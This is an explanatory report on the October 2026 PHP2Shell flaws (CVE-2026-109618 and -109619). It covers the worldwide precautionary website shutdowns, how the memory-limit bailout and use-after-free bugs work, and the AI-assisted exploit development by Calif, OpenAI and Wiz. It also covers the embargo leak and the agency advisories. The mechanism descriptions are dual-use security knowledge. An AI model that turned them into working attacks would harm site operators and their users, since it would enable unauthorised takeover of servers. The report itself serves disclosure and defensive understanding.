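# The website outages of October 2026 and the PHP flaws behind them

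## PHP and why websites were switched off

On Wednesday 21 October 2026, government portals, hospital sites, charities and businesses in many countries went offline because of two critical security flaws in PHP, the open-source programming language that builds the pages of most websites. Banks, airlines and railways from Japan to Finland also closed online services, according to Evertiq's *Websites taken offline worldwide as operators rush to patch PHP flaws* (2026). Most of the reported outages were precautionary shutdowns by operators who had not been attacked. A closure was therefore not evidence of a break-in, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *PHP security flaws force a global reckoning over website shutdowns* (2026) points out about the Dutch government's services.

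An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. According to Krebs on Security's *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026), attackers were already using exploits for the flaws by that day. It is less clear whether any attack succeeded. Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr, quoted in Greig's *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (2026), had seen attempts but no successful ones, but he expected that to change.

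### One page request, from browser to database

Suppose a resident wants to know when the council collects garden waste, and she enters her postcode in a form on the council's website. Her browser sends a request, which is a short message containing the page's address and the postcode, to a program called a web server (Apache and Nginx are two common ones). The web server can send back anything already stored as a file, such as the council's logo, but a program has to build the page with the collection dates for her postcode. On most websites, that program runs on PHP.

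The web server therefore passes the request to a worker, a server process that runs PHP and handles one request after another. Two setups are common. With mod_php, PHP runs inside the Apache web server, so the process that receives the request also runs the PHP code. With PHP-FPM, the workers form a separate service, and the web server passes requests to them.

The worker then runs the site's application, which might be WordPress or something the council commissioned. The application checks that the postcode is in a valid format and queries the database where the council stores its collection rounds. The database returns a few rows, which the application puts into a page. The worker passes the page to the web server, which sends it to the browser. The worker then clears what it held in memory for this resident and takes the next person's request.

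The council's programmers wrote only the application. PHP supplies every application with the code that reserves memory, in this case for the postcode, and the code that stops everything when something goes wrong halfway. The two flaws are in these parts, memory management and error handling. The PHP Foundation, which funds work on the language, describes them in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) as parts "that nearly every request touches". On Apache with mod_php, a stranger with no password can trigger one of the flaws before any application code has run, so even a perfect postcode check in the council's application would not prevent the damage.

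WordPress, Drupal, Joomla and Magento, all widely used systems for publishing or selling on the web, run on PHP, so a single announcement alarmed otherwise unrelated organisations. MoveTheNeedle.news notes that an organisation can depend on PHP without employing anyone who writes it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned organisations to look for PHP inside appliances and services they had bought.

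The flaws allow remote code execution, which means an attacker can run their own instructions on a server over the network. The worker on the council's server must be able to read the application's files and log in to the database to build the page, so an attacker who controls the worker gets the same access. Krebs on Security describes the possible result as full control over the server. The flaws' CVEs, which are public identifiers for known software vulnerabilities, are CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619. Both have a severity score of 9.2 out of 10. Security researchers call the pair PHP2Shell, after the "shell", the command line from which a person controls a machine.

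### Why disconnecting the server helps

An attack from outside has to arrive as a request, as the resident's postcode did. If no request can reach a PHP worker, nobody on the internet can trigger the flaw, although it is still there. The operator can leave the machine on and have the web server answer every visitor with a fixed message, without running PHP. Readers of MoveTheNeedle.news saw "503 Service Unavailable" on the Wednesday afternoon, after its IT specialist had taken the site and its content management system offline. He restored both once he had installed the update.

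Disconnecting a server does not undo an earlier break-in, and it protects the server only if the operator closes every route to PHP, including any forgotten sites on the same machine, such as an old campaign site.

The proper remedy is a patch, a software update that fixes the vulnerability. The PHP project released four patched versions on 21 October (8.5.12, 8.4.27, 8.3.36 and 8.2.35). The people who knew of the flaws had been following coordinated disclosure, which means keeping a vulnerability private until a fix is ready and then publishing both together. During the embargo, the agreed waiting time, no one informed of the vulnerability may publish it or its fix. The secret began to come out on 20 October, when the PHP team announced a release for 14:00 UTC the next day. *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026) relayed the notice to developers. The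 notice mentioned two critical vulnerabilities but did not yet identify them or the affected versions. For some hours, operators knew that a serious vulnerability existed but had no official way to fix it. Greig reports that several governments took sites offline during that time.

A web application firewall, which blocks requests resembling known attacks before they reach a website, offered partial protection. Cloudflare, whose network sits between visitors and a large number of websites, switched on rules against the PHP attacks at 3:02 UTC on 21 October. Unlike a shutdown, such a firewall keeps a site open, but an attacker who finds a new form of request may get past it.

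The PHP project no longer issues fixes for PHP 8.1 or older versions, so operators of sites running them had no official patch to wait for. They had to get a fix from somebody else or move to a newer version, which can break old application code. Otherwise, they could keep the site offline. The FBI advised operators to take down any site they could not update immediately (Ortutay, 2026, *Some websites go dark as operators address an AI-detected flaw*, Associated Press).

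### What "70% of websites" means

Nearly every account of the day included a figure of about 70%, but they used it to make different claims. According to Krebs on Security, nearly 70% of websites needed to update their core software. *Websites shut down globally after AI finds flaw* (Eadicicco and Ziady, 2026) had a headline about a flaw "affecting 70% of the internet". *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) quotes researchers at the security company Wiz to the same effect. The most careful wording was in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (2026), by Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. It says that PHP powers nearly 70% of websites and links to the survey that the number comes from.

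That survey is by W3Techs, which tracks the technologies websites use. Its *Usage statistics of server-side programming languages for websites* (2026) reported that on 26 August 2026 PHP ran on 70.2% of "all the websites whose server-side programming language we know", which excludes sites whose language W3Techs cannot identify. The share has been falling slowly, from 73.2% in October 2025. After the shutdowns, W3Techs' *World Wide Web Technology Surveys* (2026) put it at 69.0%, down 0.8 points since 1 October 2026. The figure just before the shutdowns was therefore about 69.8%, so "nearly 70%" is a fair rounding.

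W3Techs' *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that its software fetches pages much as a search engine does and searches them for telltale patterns, without looking inside the server. W3Techs also infers some technologies from others. For example, a site that runs WordPress must run PHP, and a "fair share" of the data comes from inferences like this one. WordPress matters a great deal here because it runs 39.4% of the sites in the survey, which is well over half of PHP's share. Sites can hide their technology, and W3Techs visits a typical site only about once a month. These limits don't make the estimate a bad one, but it is less exact than its decimal place suggests.

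The W3Techs figure is a share of websites, not of servers or visits. W3Techs' *Technologies Overview* limits the survey to what it calls the relevant web, leaving out redirected domains, near-duplicates and sites with no useful content. Subdomains do not count separately, so all the blogs under wordpress.com make up one website. A small bakery's site counts the same as a national tax portal. PHP is less common among busier sites. In March 2026, W3Techs' *Usage of PHP as server-side programming language broken down by ranking* (2026) found it on 57.8% of the top 1,000 sites, compared with 71.9% overall.

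Nearly all of these sites had the vulnerable code, but whether an attacker could take one over depended on its setup. Wiz's researchers found that every PHP version from the last decade has at least one of the two flaws. The PHP Foundation says that the flaws allow an attack "under the right conditions". Researchers demonstrated a full takeover with default settings on Apache with mod_php. They also confirmed remote code execution on PHP-FPM, but through particular paths in the application's code, which some sites may lack. W3Techs detected Apache on 21.0% of sites, and some of those will use PHP-FPM. That figure is not an upper limit, because other Apache servers go undetected behind services such as Cloudflare. Still, it suggests that the easiest target, Apache with mod_php, was much less common than PHP itself.

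W3Techs' *Usage statistics of PHP for websites* (2025) is a better guide to how much work lay ahead. In October 2025, nearly 48% of PHP sites still ran version 7 or older, all of which are unsupported. A year later, Joviane Jardim of the security firm Detectify gave Greig a similar estimate, that roughly half of PHP sites run older versions.

The share of sites that went down was orders of magnitude below 70%. On 21 October, Greig reported that hundreds of websites had gone down, whereas W3Techs's sample contains many millions. Hundreds must be an undercount, since a small firm that closes its web shop for an afternoon does not make the news. Even if the true number was a thousand times higher, the great majority of PHP sites stayed up. Quintin's remark that "a large percentage of sites" went down probably describes how the week felt to someone who often uses government services and technical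 sites.

### The names, and the outages of November

PHP2Shell refers to the flaws, but the event itself never got a settled name. Quintin reported that people's "nerdiest friends" were calling it "The Vulnerability Apocalypse". "PHP-ocalypse" is a pun on the same idea, limited to PHP. Pereira (2026), in *Black October*, attributes the name "Black October" to security professionals, who used it for all of the month's incidents, including compromised software packages that put passwords and cloud credentials at risk.

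A similar word, "Vulnageddon", refers to a different set of events, the failures of several large American systems between 12 and 17 November 2026. Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, lists the main ones for *Newsweek*. Microsoft's email service faltered worldwide for most of a day. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures at every airport in the country. A software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed online banking at major banks, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost its classified internal network. Officials tied none of the failures to hackers. The FAA was investigating with a contractor that had been installing a new router. The journalist Nicole Perlroth wrote that what she was hearing fitted the official message that most of the trouble came from "screwy updates". Whittaker (2026), in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we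 just noticing them more?*, adds that when people ask whether a big outage was a cyberattack, the answer is almost always no.

In October, operators switched off working websites only because they feared hackers. Hackers had not brought the sites down, so the closures don't fit either side of that question very well. The November outages were unintended, and most seem to have happened while staff or contractors were changing something.

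The NSA outage is connected to the patching that followed the PHP flaws. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told Fox Business that some systems, including at the NSA, had not come back up as expected after this patching (quoted in Parekh, 2026).

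## The two flaws and how they were found

Both flaws come from the way PHP abandons a request halfway. Normally, as with the resident's garden waste dates, the worker sends the page and then clears its memory in an orderly way. After a fatal error, PHP jumps out of whatever code it was running and goes straight to the clean-up, a jump its developers call a bailout. The interrupted code never finishes, so anything it was putting together stays as it was at that moment.

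This matters more because the worker normally survives the error and takes the next request. PHP is also written in C, which lets a program work directly with memory addresses and does not check that an address still leads to the right data. If the clean-up or the next request relies on something the bailout left unfinished, the worker can read or overwrite the wrong part of its own memory. In *PHP2Shell*, Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues (2026) trace all the bugs they reported for Wiz to this pattern.

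### CVE-2026-109618: half-built data

PHP limits the memory each request can use, to 128 megabytes by default, so that one badly written page cannot use up all of the server's memory. A request that needs more ends in a fatal error. This is normally harmless, and the visitor just sees an error page.

To handle a request, PHP builds internal records of what the visitor sent. For each record, it reserves some memory, writes the contents into it and notes where everything is. If the request reaches its memory limit between two of these steps, the bailout leaves a half-built record. Some of its fields hold proper values, while others may hold whatever was in that piece of memory before.

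The clean-up then goes through the records to release their memory. It can treat the invalid data as valid, according to the advisory summarised in *PHP Security Releases Fix Two Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Barnes, 2026). The worker might then follow an address that PHP never filled in, which would probably cause a crash. But an attacker who can influence what the leftover memory contains may be able to make the worker run instructions of their choice.

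### CVE-2026-109619: memory from an earlier request

Triggering this flaw takes at least two requests to the same worker. When a request ends, PHP frees its memory so the worker can reuse it. PHP must also clear any stored addresses that point to the old request's data, but a fatal error at the wrong point can leave one in place.

The next request should still be safe, because PHP resets its internal state when a request begins. The flaw is that the worker can use the old address before PHP resets it. By then, the memory at that address may hold something else, such as data the new visitor has just sent, and the worker will treat it as the original data. Programmers call this mistake a use-after-free.

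### What researchers demonstrated

Wiz reported four bugs to the PHP project, which grouped them under the two CVEs. None of the attacks required a password.

| CVE | Part of PHP involved | What Wiz demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-109618 | The record of how much of an uploaded file has arrived | Remote code execution on WordPress, Drupal and Joomla |
| CVE-2026-109618 | The worker's memory | Reading that memory from outside, whatever the application |
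| CVE-2026-109619 | The list of function calls that PHP produces after a fatal error | Remote code execution on Drupal |
| CVE-2026-109619 | OPcache, a store of compiled code that workers share | Remote code execution on WordPress |

The named applications were only examples. The memory-reading attack runs no code, but the worker memory it reads may contain passwords, login tokens or certificates, including some from other visitors' requests. An attacker who has copied these can still use them after the operator installs the patch.

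The division between the two CVEs is less clear than it appears in the table. Wiz puts the upload bug under CVE-2026-109618, but the advisory, as Barnes relays it, recommends turning off upload tracking as a defence against CVE-2026-109619. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the bugs share a cause and Wiz's researchers had to combine several of them to build an exploit.

There is strong evidence that the attack works remotely on Apache with mod_php. Alexandre Daubois, who handles reports for the PHP security team and read both advisories and the code changes, confirms in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) that the people who reported CVE-2026-109618 carried out the attack over the network. The attacker's code runs under the web server's account, so taking over the rest of the machine may require another weakness.

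Daubois writes that the people who reported the flaws had analysed the source code and considered PHP-FPM vulnerable, but had no complete exploit for it. On the same day, however, the PHP Foundation, for which he works, announced confirmed attacks through application code. *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security firm Calif, one of the three organisations that reported the flaws, also describes a reliable exploit against PHP-FPM. Daubois probably meant only attacks that work before any application code runs, which would resolve the apparent conflict. Few operators using PHP-FPM could have checked every path through their application in an afternoon.

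The PHP Foundation confirms that CVE-2026-109619 is a use-after-free that can crash a worker, and it credits the reporter with a full takeover of one real application on mod_php. Wiz lists two applications. Nobody has described an attack through this flaw that works regardless of which application a site runs.

Despite these differences, both flaws have the same severity score, 9.2. According to The Hacker News, this score uses version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A score of 10.0 circulated before the release, but it came from the leaked material, much of which was inaccurate.

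### Which versions have the flaws

Published accounts disagree about how far back the problem goes. Decipher's *Critical PHP Flaws Disclosed, Patches Out Now* (2026) lists PHP 5, 6, 7 and 8, although PHP 6 was never released. Tzadik and colleagues put the start at version 5.4, released in 2012, so their range is longer than the decade they mention.

The advisory is the source to rely on for which versions CVE-2026-109618 affects. In it, Daubois lists every version below 8.2.35 and, in each of the three newer series, every version below the patched release. There is no lower limit, so PHP 7 and PHP 5 are included. The security team also published source code fixes for three unsupported versions, 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1.

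A plausible reason the affected versions start at 5.4 is that PHP began tracking upload progress in that version, and one of Wiz's four bugs is in that feature. Other bugs are much newer. The advisory's recommendation to switch off the list of function calls after a fatal error applies only to PHP 8.5, which introduced the setting. The set of bugs varies with the version, which is probably why Wiz says only that each unpatched version since 5.4 has "at least one" of them.

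### What people knew before 2026

In 2004, the security researcher Stefan Esser had already found a way to attack PHP remotely through its memory limit. He considered the flaw so serious that he never released his exploit. Two commercial companies, CORE and Immunity, later wrote private ones. Esser is now part of Calif, which begins its history of PHP2Shell with this episode.

Calif's next clue is a 2020 bug report that very long variables could make PHP run out of memory and leave temporary files behind. The leftover files looked merely untidy, and not much came of the report. In hindsight, it was a sign that PHP did not always clean up properly after running out of memory.

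The problem came up again in 2024, during PHP's first external security audit in years. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for it, the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF) organised it and the French security company Quarkslab carried it out. Over two months, the auditors worked out which attacks PHP had to withstand, read the code by hand, tested it while it ran and assessed its cryptography. Pronskiy (2025) announced the audit's completion on behalf of the PHP Foundation in *PHP Core Security Audit Results*.

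Accounts differ on who noticed the memory problem. Calif says OSTIF and Quarkslab rediscovered it. The PHP Foundation says, in more detail, that a PHP developer it had under contract saw the first signs while fixing a different issue from Quarkslab's list. The Foundation's account seems more credible because the Foundation is closer to the events and the account is unflattering to it, since one of its own contractors would have encountered the problem two years before the emergency.

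The developers suspected in 2024 that the problem might be exploitable, but they could not find a concrete way to exploit it, and they had other bugs from the audit whose harm was clear. The security team did try to fix it. Calif does not mention this attempt and says only that no one proved the bug was exploitable, "hence the bug was not fixed".

It developed several competing fixes, but each had a serious drawback. Some would have broken existing PHP code. Others required changes to many third-party extensions, which are add-ons to PHP itself. Hundreds of unrelated people may maintain these extensions, and the security team thought it impossible to coordinate them all. A fix could also create new ways to knock a site offline. For example, if PHP ended the worker after every out-of-memory error, no corrupt data could survive, but anyone able to cause such errors could keep a site busy restarting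 its workers.

The temporary settings that the PHP team recommended in October involve a similar trade-off. One removes PHP's memory limit so that a request can't hit it at the wrong moment. But then nothing in PHP stops a single request from using up the server's memory, so the advisory also recommends setting a limit outside PHP, ideally one that ends only the worker handling that request. The PHP team did not consider a server safe even with all the recommended settings in place.

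The security team decided by consensus, so a member with doubts about a fix could hold it up, and everyone feared shipping the wrong one. The few developers who knew this part of PHP well enough had many other duties. Work on the fix stopped and restarted repeatedly over months. The PHP Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames the team's decision process and lack of resources. The team has since begun to allow majority decisions.

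Some caution was reasonable, because a fix that broke extensions would certainly have damaged a great many websites, and in 2024 the attack was only a theory. But the 2004 case had already shown that attackers could turn a badly handled memory limit into remote code execution. It is hard to see why choosing between imperfect fixes should have taken two years, and the Foundation does not try to defend the delay.

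### The search in the summer of 2026

By 2026, researchers were using AI models to look for flaws in widely used software. Earlier that year, the PHP Foundation had worked with Alpha-Omega, a project that funds open-source security, to scan PHP with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. The Foundation doesn't give the scan's results, so it is unclear whether Mythos missed the flaws or pointed to the weakness without showing how to exploit it. But the Foundation writes that the full impact became clear only with the reports of August and September, so the scan evidently did not produce a convincing attack.

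The decisive search came out of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for open-source software. It is part of a larger effort that OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) presents as a move from finding vulnerabilities to fixing them faster. AI models can produce reports much faster than a small group of volunteers can read them, and the programme is meant to deal with this. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* explains that each project therefore starts by consulting the maintainers, and that security engineers check the findings before passing them on. The engineers also help write patches and tests. The security company Trail of Bits committed its whole research organisation to the first phase, while Calif and HackerOne help with sorting reports, disclosure and further searches.

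Between 1 July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

Calif chose PHP after OpenAI invited it to join the programme. Esser put the firm in touch with Volker Dusch, the PHP Foundation's AI Security Engineer in Residence. Dusch agreed to an audit, which began on 30 July. Calif's researchers didn't expect to find anything critical. Earlier in the year, they had looked for remnants of an older class of PHP bugs and found nothing exploitable by default, and they believed every AI lab had already examined PHP at length.

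The researchers had a result by 1 August. Calif attributes it to "asking the right questions related to Stefan's earlier findings", meaning that they focused the search on the memory limit because of Esser's work in 2004. They found a way to make PHP run out of memory and a point where this interruption did damage, and used both to build an attack on WordPress. They kept looking because they believed that the first bug is seldom the best one. They then found two more interruption points, which they used to build attacks on mod_php and PHP-FPM.

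On 11 August, a Calif researcher whom the PHP Foundation names as Ryan A reported remote code execution with the same root cause as the 2024 problem. OpenAI independently reported that root cause the same day. The Foundation says Wiz followed with further ways of attacking it on 24 August. OpenAI reported more on 18 September. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (21 October 2026), a post about the response, credits Wiz with independently discovering both vulnerabilities. Both accounts of Wiz's part can be true, because a team can find a flaw without knowing that someone else has already reported its cause.

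### What the AI models did

Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability*, writes that the model played "a key role" in identifying the issue. The researchers at Calif clearly supplied the historical lead, but it's less clear how they and the model divided the work. OpenAI's cybersecurity tests suggest that the model needed some help. According to the *GPT-5.6 system card*, OpenAI's report on the model's abilities and risks, Sol could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out autonomous attacks from beginning to end.

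Wiz is more specific about the work, though it describes the models it used only as "frontier" models, meaning the most capable ones available. An exploit of this kind has to put the right data in the right place in a worker's memory, and the memory layout differs between applications. A person can work it out by trying something, seeing how the worker crashes, and adjusting, but this is slow and tedious. Tzadik and colleagues report that the models let them develop and adapt working exploits for several applications within hours. They judged the chain of steps to be at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve.

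The PHP team used an OpenAI tool called Daybreak Red to check reports and exploits, and it used AI to group reports that had the same cause. People still made every decision and worked on every patch.

### Whether AI found the flaw

Many headlines credited AI with finding the flaws. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), an article for *The Next Web*, ran under a headline saying that AI had found two critical flaws. Wiz wrote in its own title that AI "uncovers" them.

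For CVE-2026-109618, this is misleading. The maintainers had known of the underlying weakness since 2024, had guessed that it might be exploitable and had written several possible fixes, but they didn't have an attack. Researchers developed one in 2026 with a great deal of help from AI, which made the bug an emergency. The body of Wiz's post is more accurate than its title, since it describes models "turning a longstanding flaw into an exploit".

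Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* is more accurate in its full headline, which says AI-assisted researchers turned a two-year-old bug into working exploits in two weeks. Two weeks is about right, since Calif's report came 12 days after the audit began. The maintainers had known of the bug for two years, but the code is much older. The headline also says the bug stumped human developers. They did fail to find an attack, but the fix was delayed because they couldn't agree on how to fix the bug.

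The case for crediting AI with the discovery may be stronger for CVE-2026-109619. The Foundation connects the 2024 discovery only with CVE-2026-109618, and nothing in its account suggests that the maintainers already knew about the surviving addresses. Still, the two flaws are closely related, and a thorough fix for the first might also have removed the second.

The timing is the best evidence that the models made a large difference. Developers with a deep knowledge of PHP had found no attack in 2024, and then three organisations reported the problem within two weeks of each other in August 2026. But the developers in 2024 had little time for the question, whereas Calif had a dedicated audit and a colleague who had attacked the memory limit before. Two of the three organisations were also working in the same OpenAI programme. If Calif is right that other labs had already searched PHP with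 AI, then having a strong model was not enough, and knowing where to look mattered a lot. Nobody has tested how equally good researchers would do with the same lead and the same two weeks but no model.

OpenAI and Wiz, which made these claims, both gain if people believe AI has changed what hackers can do, because OpenAI sells the model and Wiz sells protection against attacks. But the exploits worked, and the PHP team took them seriously enough to change its plans completely.

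Constantin also attributes to OpenAI the claim that AI found the problem before attackers did. That may well be true, but it is difficult to know. At least three parties had private exploits for the earlier memory-limit flaw in 2004, and a careful attacker who had a private exploit in 2025 would have had good reason to keep it secret.

### The fix

From 11 August, the fix was the top priority for everyone working on security at the PHP Foundation. The Foundation says its funding let several people work on it full time, and that they eventually worked through weekends and around the clock. The patched versions came out 71 days after Calif's report, more than five times as long as it had taken to find a working attack.

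As in 2024, a repair could slow PHP down or break the extensions. The team chose to fix the common cause rather than only the holes that Calif, OpenAI and Wiz had reported. The official changelog, which The Dev Dispatch's *PHP 8.5.12 veröffentlicht* (2026) reproduces, has a single entry for both CVEs: "Avoid state corruption via bailout". It credits five developers, listed as Arnaud, ilutov, Jakub Zelenka, ndossche and Nicolas Grekas.

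PHP 8.5.12 contained 90 fixes in 29 components, including fixes for bugs unrelated to PHP2Shell, such as a crash in the part of PHP that optimises code. Operators who installed the update in a hurry were therefore taking on many other changes at the same time. For the three unsupported versions, the security team kept its source code fixes to a minimum.

OpenAI used the experience to draw up a five-stage plan for handling flaws found with AI. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* on 22 October that under this plan the maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. The PHP disclosure had been due that day, but a leak led the team to release the patches a day early.

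The PHP2Shell patch was incomplete, although Tzadik and colleagues wrote on 21 October that it removed every variant of the problem. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that the incomplete patch was one reason the PHP project fixed seven more critical flaws on 19 November.

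## The leak, the early release and the advice to go offline

The PHP team had planned to release the patches at 14:00 UTC on Thursday 22 October. After the leak on Tuesday, it released them at about 13:40 UTC on Wednesday. For almost 23 hours, anyone who followed security news could know that PHP had two severe flaws, but operators had no official fix to install. Many operators took their sites offline during that time.

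### Who knew in advance

Many people had to know about the flaws early because the PHP project publishes only source code, and few operators install PHP from source. Volker Dusch of the PHP Foundation explained in an interview with Barnes (2026), *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, that a fix usually goes first to distributors such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat, whose versions of Linux run on many servers. It also goes into the official PHP images on Docker Hub, which are ready-to-run copies of PHP with everything it needs, and into the images that others build on top of them. The distributors needed the patch before the announcement so that their users could install it straight away.

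The PHP team also worked with firewall vendors, who needed time to write rules against the attacks. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts where the team had no direct contacts. Close to 100 vendors were observing the embargo, according to Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation.

Nothing technical stopped any of them from using the patch early, but Daniel Scherzer, a PHP release manager with access to it, left his own PHP website unpatched. He explained on PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026) that the community had trusted him with the fix so that he could help release PHP, and he did not think he should use it for himself.

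In August, the PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) set two conditions for going public: "a fixed version exists and users can protect themselves". When the leak came, a fixed version existed, but most users had no easy way to get it.

### From the leak to the patch

The main times are below in UTC and in Central European Summer Time (CEST), which is two hours ahead.

| UTC | CEST | Event |
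|---|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | about 17:00 | The two CVE numbers begin to circulate online |
| 20 October, later that day | evening | The PHP team announces a release for 14:00 UTC the next day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | about 22:00 | Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake |
| 21 October, 07:41 | 09:41 | Chainguard publishes PHP images that contain the fix |
| 21 October, 13:35 | 15:35 | Scherzer uploads the patched code |
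| 21 October, about 13:40 | about 15:40 | The PHP team releases the patched versions |
| 22 October, 14:00 | 16:00 | Original target for the release |

Constantin's *A structural failure* (2026) reports that the CVE numbers appeared on forums and social media with the wrong release time and severity score, but without technical details. One of the posts was on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Its author described two remote code execution flaws in versions going back to PHP 5 and expected them to be disclosed on 22 October, according to Poireault's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (2026). watchTowr then confirmed that both CVEs were awaiting publication.

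According to EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026), the Foundation later gave 14:00 UTC on 22 October as its original target for the release, so the forum user had the right day when they posted. Poireault treats the date as the user's mistake because the PHP team had announced the release for the 21st.

The user later apologised on the forum. According to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, the user had wanted to alert people who plan around PHP's four-week release cycle, and their contact had told them there was no embargo. If that is right, the contact or whoever informed the contact had already broken confidence before the user posted. Other users were also leaking information.

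Releasing the patch that evening would have closed the gap almost at once. According to Constantin, the Foundation's reason for waiting was that distributors were still packaging the fix, so many users would have had no easy way to update. Even releasing it a day early was a strain on the volunteers who package PHP for Ubuntu, Debian and Red Hat, who according to PHP Architect interrupted their holidays to have their packages ready.

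The PHP team's announcement, as quoted by Redmond, also allowed for an earlier release if details of either flaw became public or "evidence of active exploitation" appeared.

Within hours, Calif put the first condition in doubt by releasing a video of the exploit working against real targets. The firm deleted it, but copies had already spread. The Foundation complained that the video "accelerated development" of other people's exploits (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*).

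A video of an attack is much less useful to an attacker than the program that carries it out. Kelly (2026) reported in *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* that someone had published a working exploit that week, but this may refer to the video. The Foundation monitored several supposed exploits on Tuesday evening and found none that worked. Dusch checked some of the screenshots on social media and found that several showed attacks that worked only against a specially modified copy of PHP, not the standard image from Docker Hub.

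The release took a few minutes. Scherzer, who had slept for about four hours, used three commands to upload all the patched code in a single operation. If the fixes had come out separately, an attacker could have used the fix for one version to attack sites running the others. *PHP servers face two 9.2-rated flaws that let attackers run code* (Rijo, 2026) gives the release time as 13:30 UTC. The more commonly reported time, 13:40, comes from a joint statement by the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA), reported by EconoTimes. Scherzer says he uploaded the code at 13:35, just before the public disclosure, which fits 13:40 better.

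### Why sites closed before there was a fix

The release came about 22 hours and 40 minutes after the first leak. After a normal disclosure, operators can read what the flaw is, check whether their site has it and install the patch. On the Wednesday morning, they couldn't do any of this. They did not know whether the attack worked on their version of PHP or on their setup, and the PHP team could not tell them without helping attackers. Operators had to either leave their sites online and risk an attack or take them offline.

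The announcement may have made taking a site offline easier to accept, because it gave an end time. A manager who would refuse to shut a public service indefinitely might agree to do so until the afternoon. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that "lots of sites chose to go dark in anticipation" of the patches.

The timing was especially awkward for Europe. In Amsterdam, the CVE numbers began to circulate at 17:00 on Tuesday, as offices were closing, and the patch arrived at 15:40 on Wednesday, so staff spent most of a working day with a warning and no fix. In Tokyo, the gap lasted from midnight until 22:40 on Wednesday, which covered the whole working day. In New York, it lasted from 11:00 on Tuesday until 9:40 on Wednesday, so an administrator who had missed the news on Tuesday could have come in the next morning to find the patch ready.

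This probably helps explain why so many early reports, such as Cerrudo's *PHP Vulnerability Fallout After European Government Websites Go Offline* (2026), were about Europe. Another likely reason is that European agencies began to advise going offline before there was a patch, whereas the American advice came with the patch or later.

### What the agencies advised before the patch

CERT-EU, the computer emergency team for the EU's institutions, published one of the first official warnings. Its *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026) is timestamped 20:33 on 20 October, with no time zone, but the revision history dates the first version to 21 October. CERT-EU told organisations to find their PHP applications and prepare to patch them immediately. If they could not patch immediately, they should "consider isolating internet-facing applications from public networks until a fix is available".

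On the evening of 20 October, nobody could patch immediately, so the condition applied to every PHP site that CERT-EU was addressing, although the advice sounds as if it was meant for a minority of slow or unlucky organisations. An organisation that read the sentence literally had to consider disconnecting everything. CERT-EU wrote "consider", which left the decision to the operator, but a cautious IT department may not have put much weight on that word.

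CERT-EU also gave two slightly different end points for the isolation. In the summary, it lasts until a fix "is available", which was 15:40 CEST on Wednesday. In the recommendations, it lasts until a fix "can be applied", which could be days later for an organisation with hundreds of sites. The second wording is safer, because a server stays vulnerable until someone installs the patch.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also issued its warning, *Critical security issue affecting PHP*, before the patch. It encouraged organisations to "prepare for immediate updating of systems using PHP".

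CERT-FR, the French government's emergency team, was more specific about who should disconnect. Its 21 October alert, *Multiples vulnérabilités dans PHP* (2026), which still describes the patch as forthcoming, recommends isolating equipment that runs an unsupported version of PHP (8.1 or older), then moving to a supported version once the patch is out. Operators could check immediately whether this applied to them, and sites on unsupported versions seemed the least likely to get an official patch.

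CERT-FR also listed two temporary measures but warned that it had not validated them. One was to switch off PHP's tracking of upload progress, which would help against only one of the flaws. The other was to block "multipart" requests, which browsers normally use to upload files. A site could stay open with these measures, but visitors could no longer send it documents or photos.

The first measure was a strong clue to where one of the flaws was. PHP's announcement had not mentioned uploads, and CERT-EU had written that no technical details were available. CERT-FR may have got the information from a confidential source or from the leaks. Either way, a public government alert included some of the embargoed detail before the patch came out.

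### What the agencies advised after the patch

The American agencies attached similar conditions to going offline, but by then many operators could update instead. In its advisory of 21 October, the NSA (2026) referred to the patch as already released. It told users to list everything that relied on PHP, install vendors' patches and replace versions that could no longer get them. It recommended that organisations "take the system offline until it can be fully mitigated" only if "an immediate update is not feasible".

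The FBI's advice to go offline had the same condition. Ortutay reported the advice at 17:44 UTC, about four hours after the release, and also reported that fixes were available. The FBI may have issued it somewhat earlier, but it makes most sense if a patch already existed.

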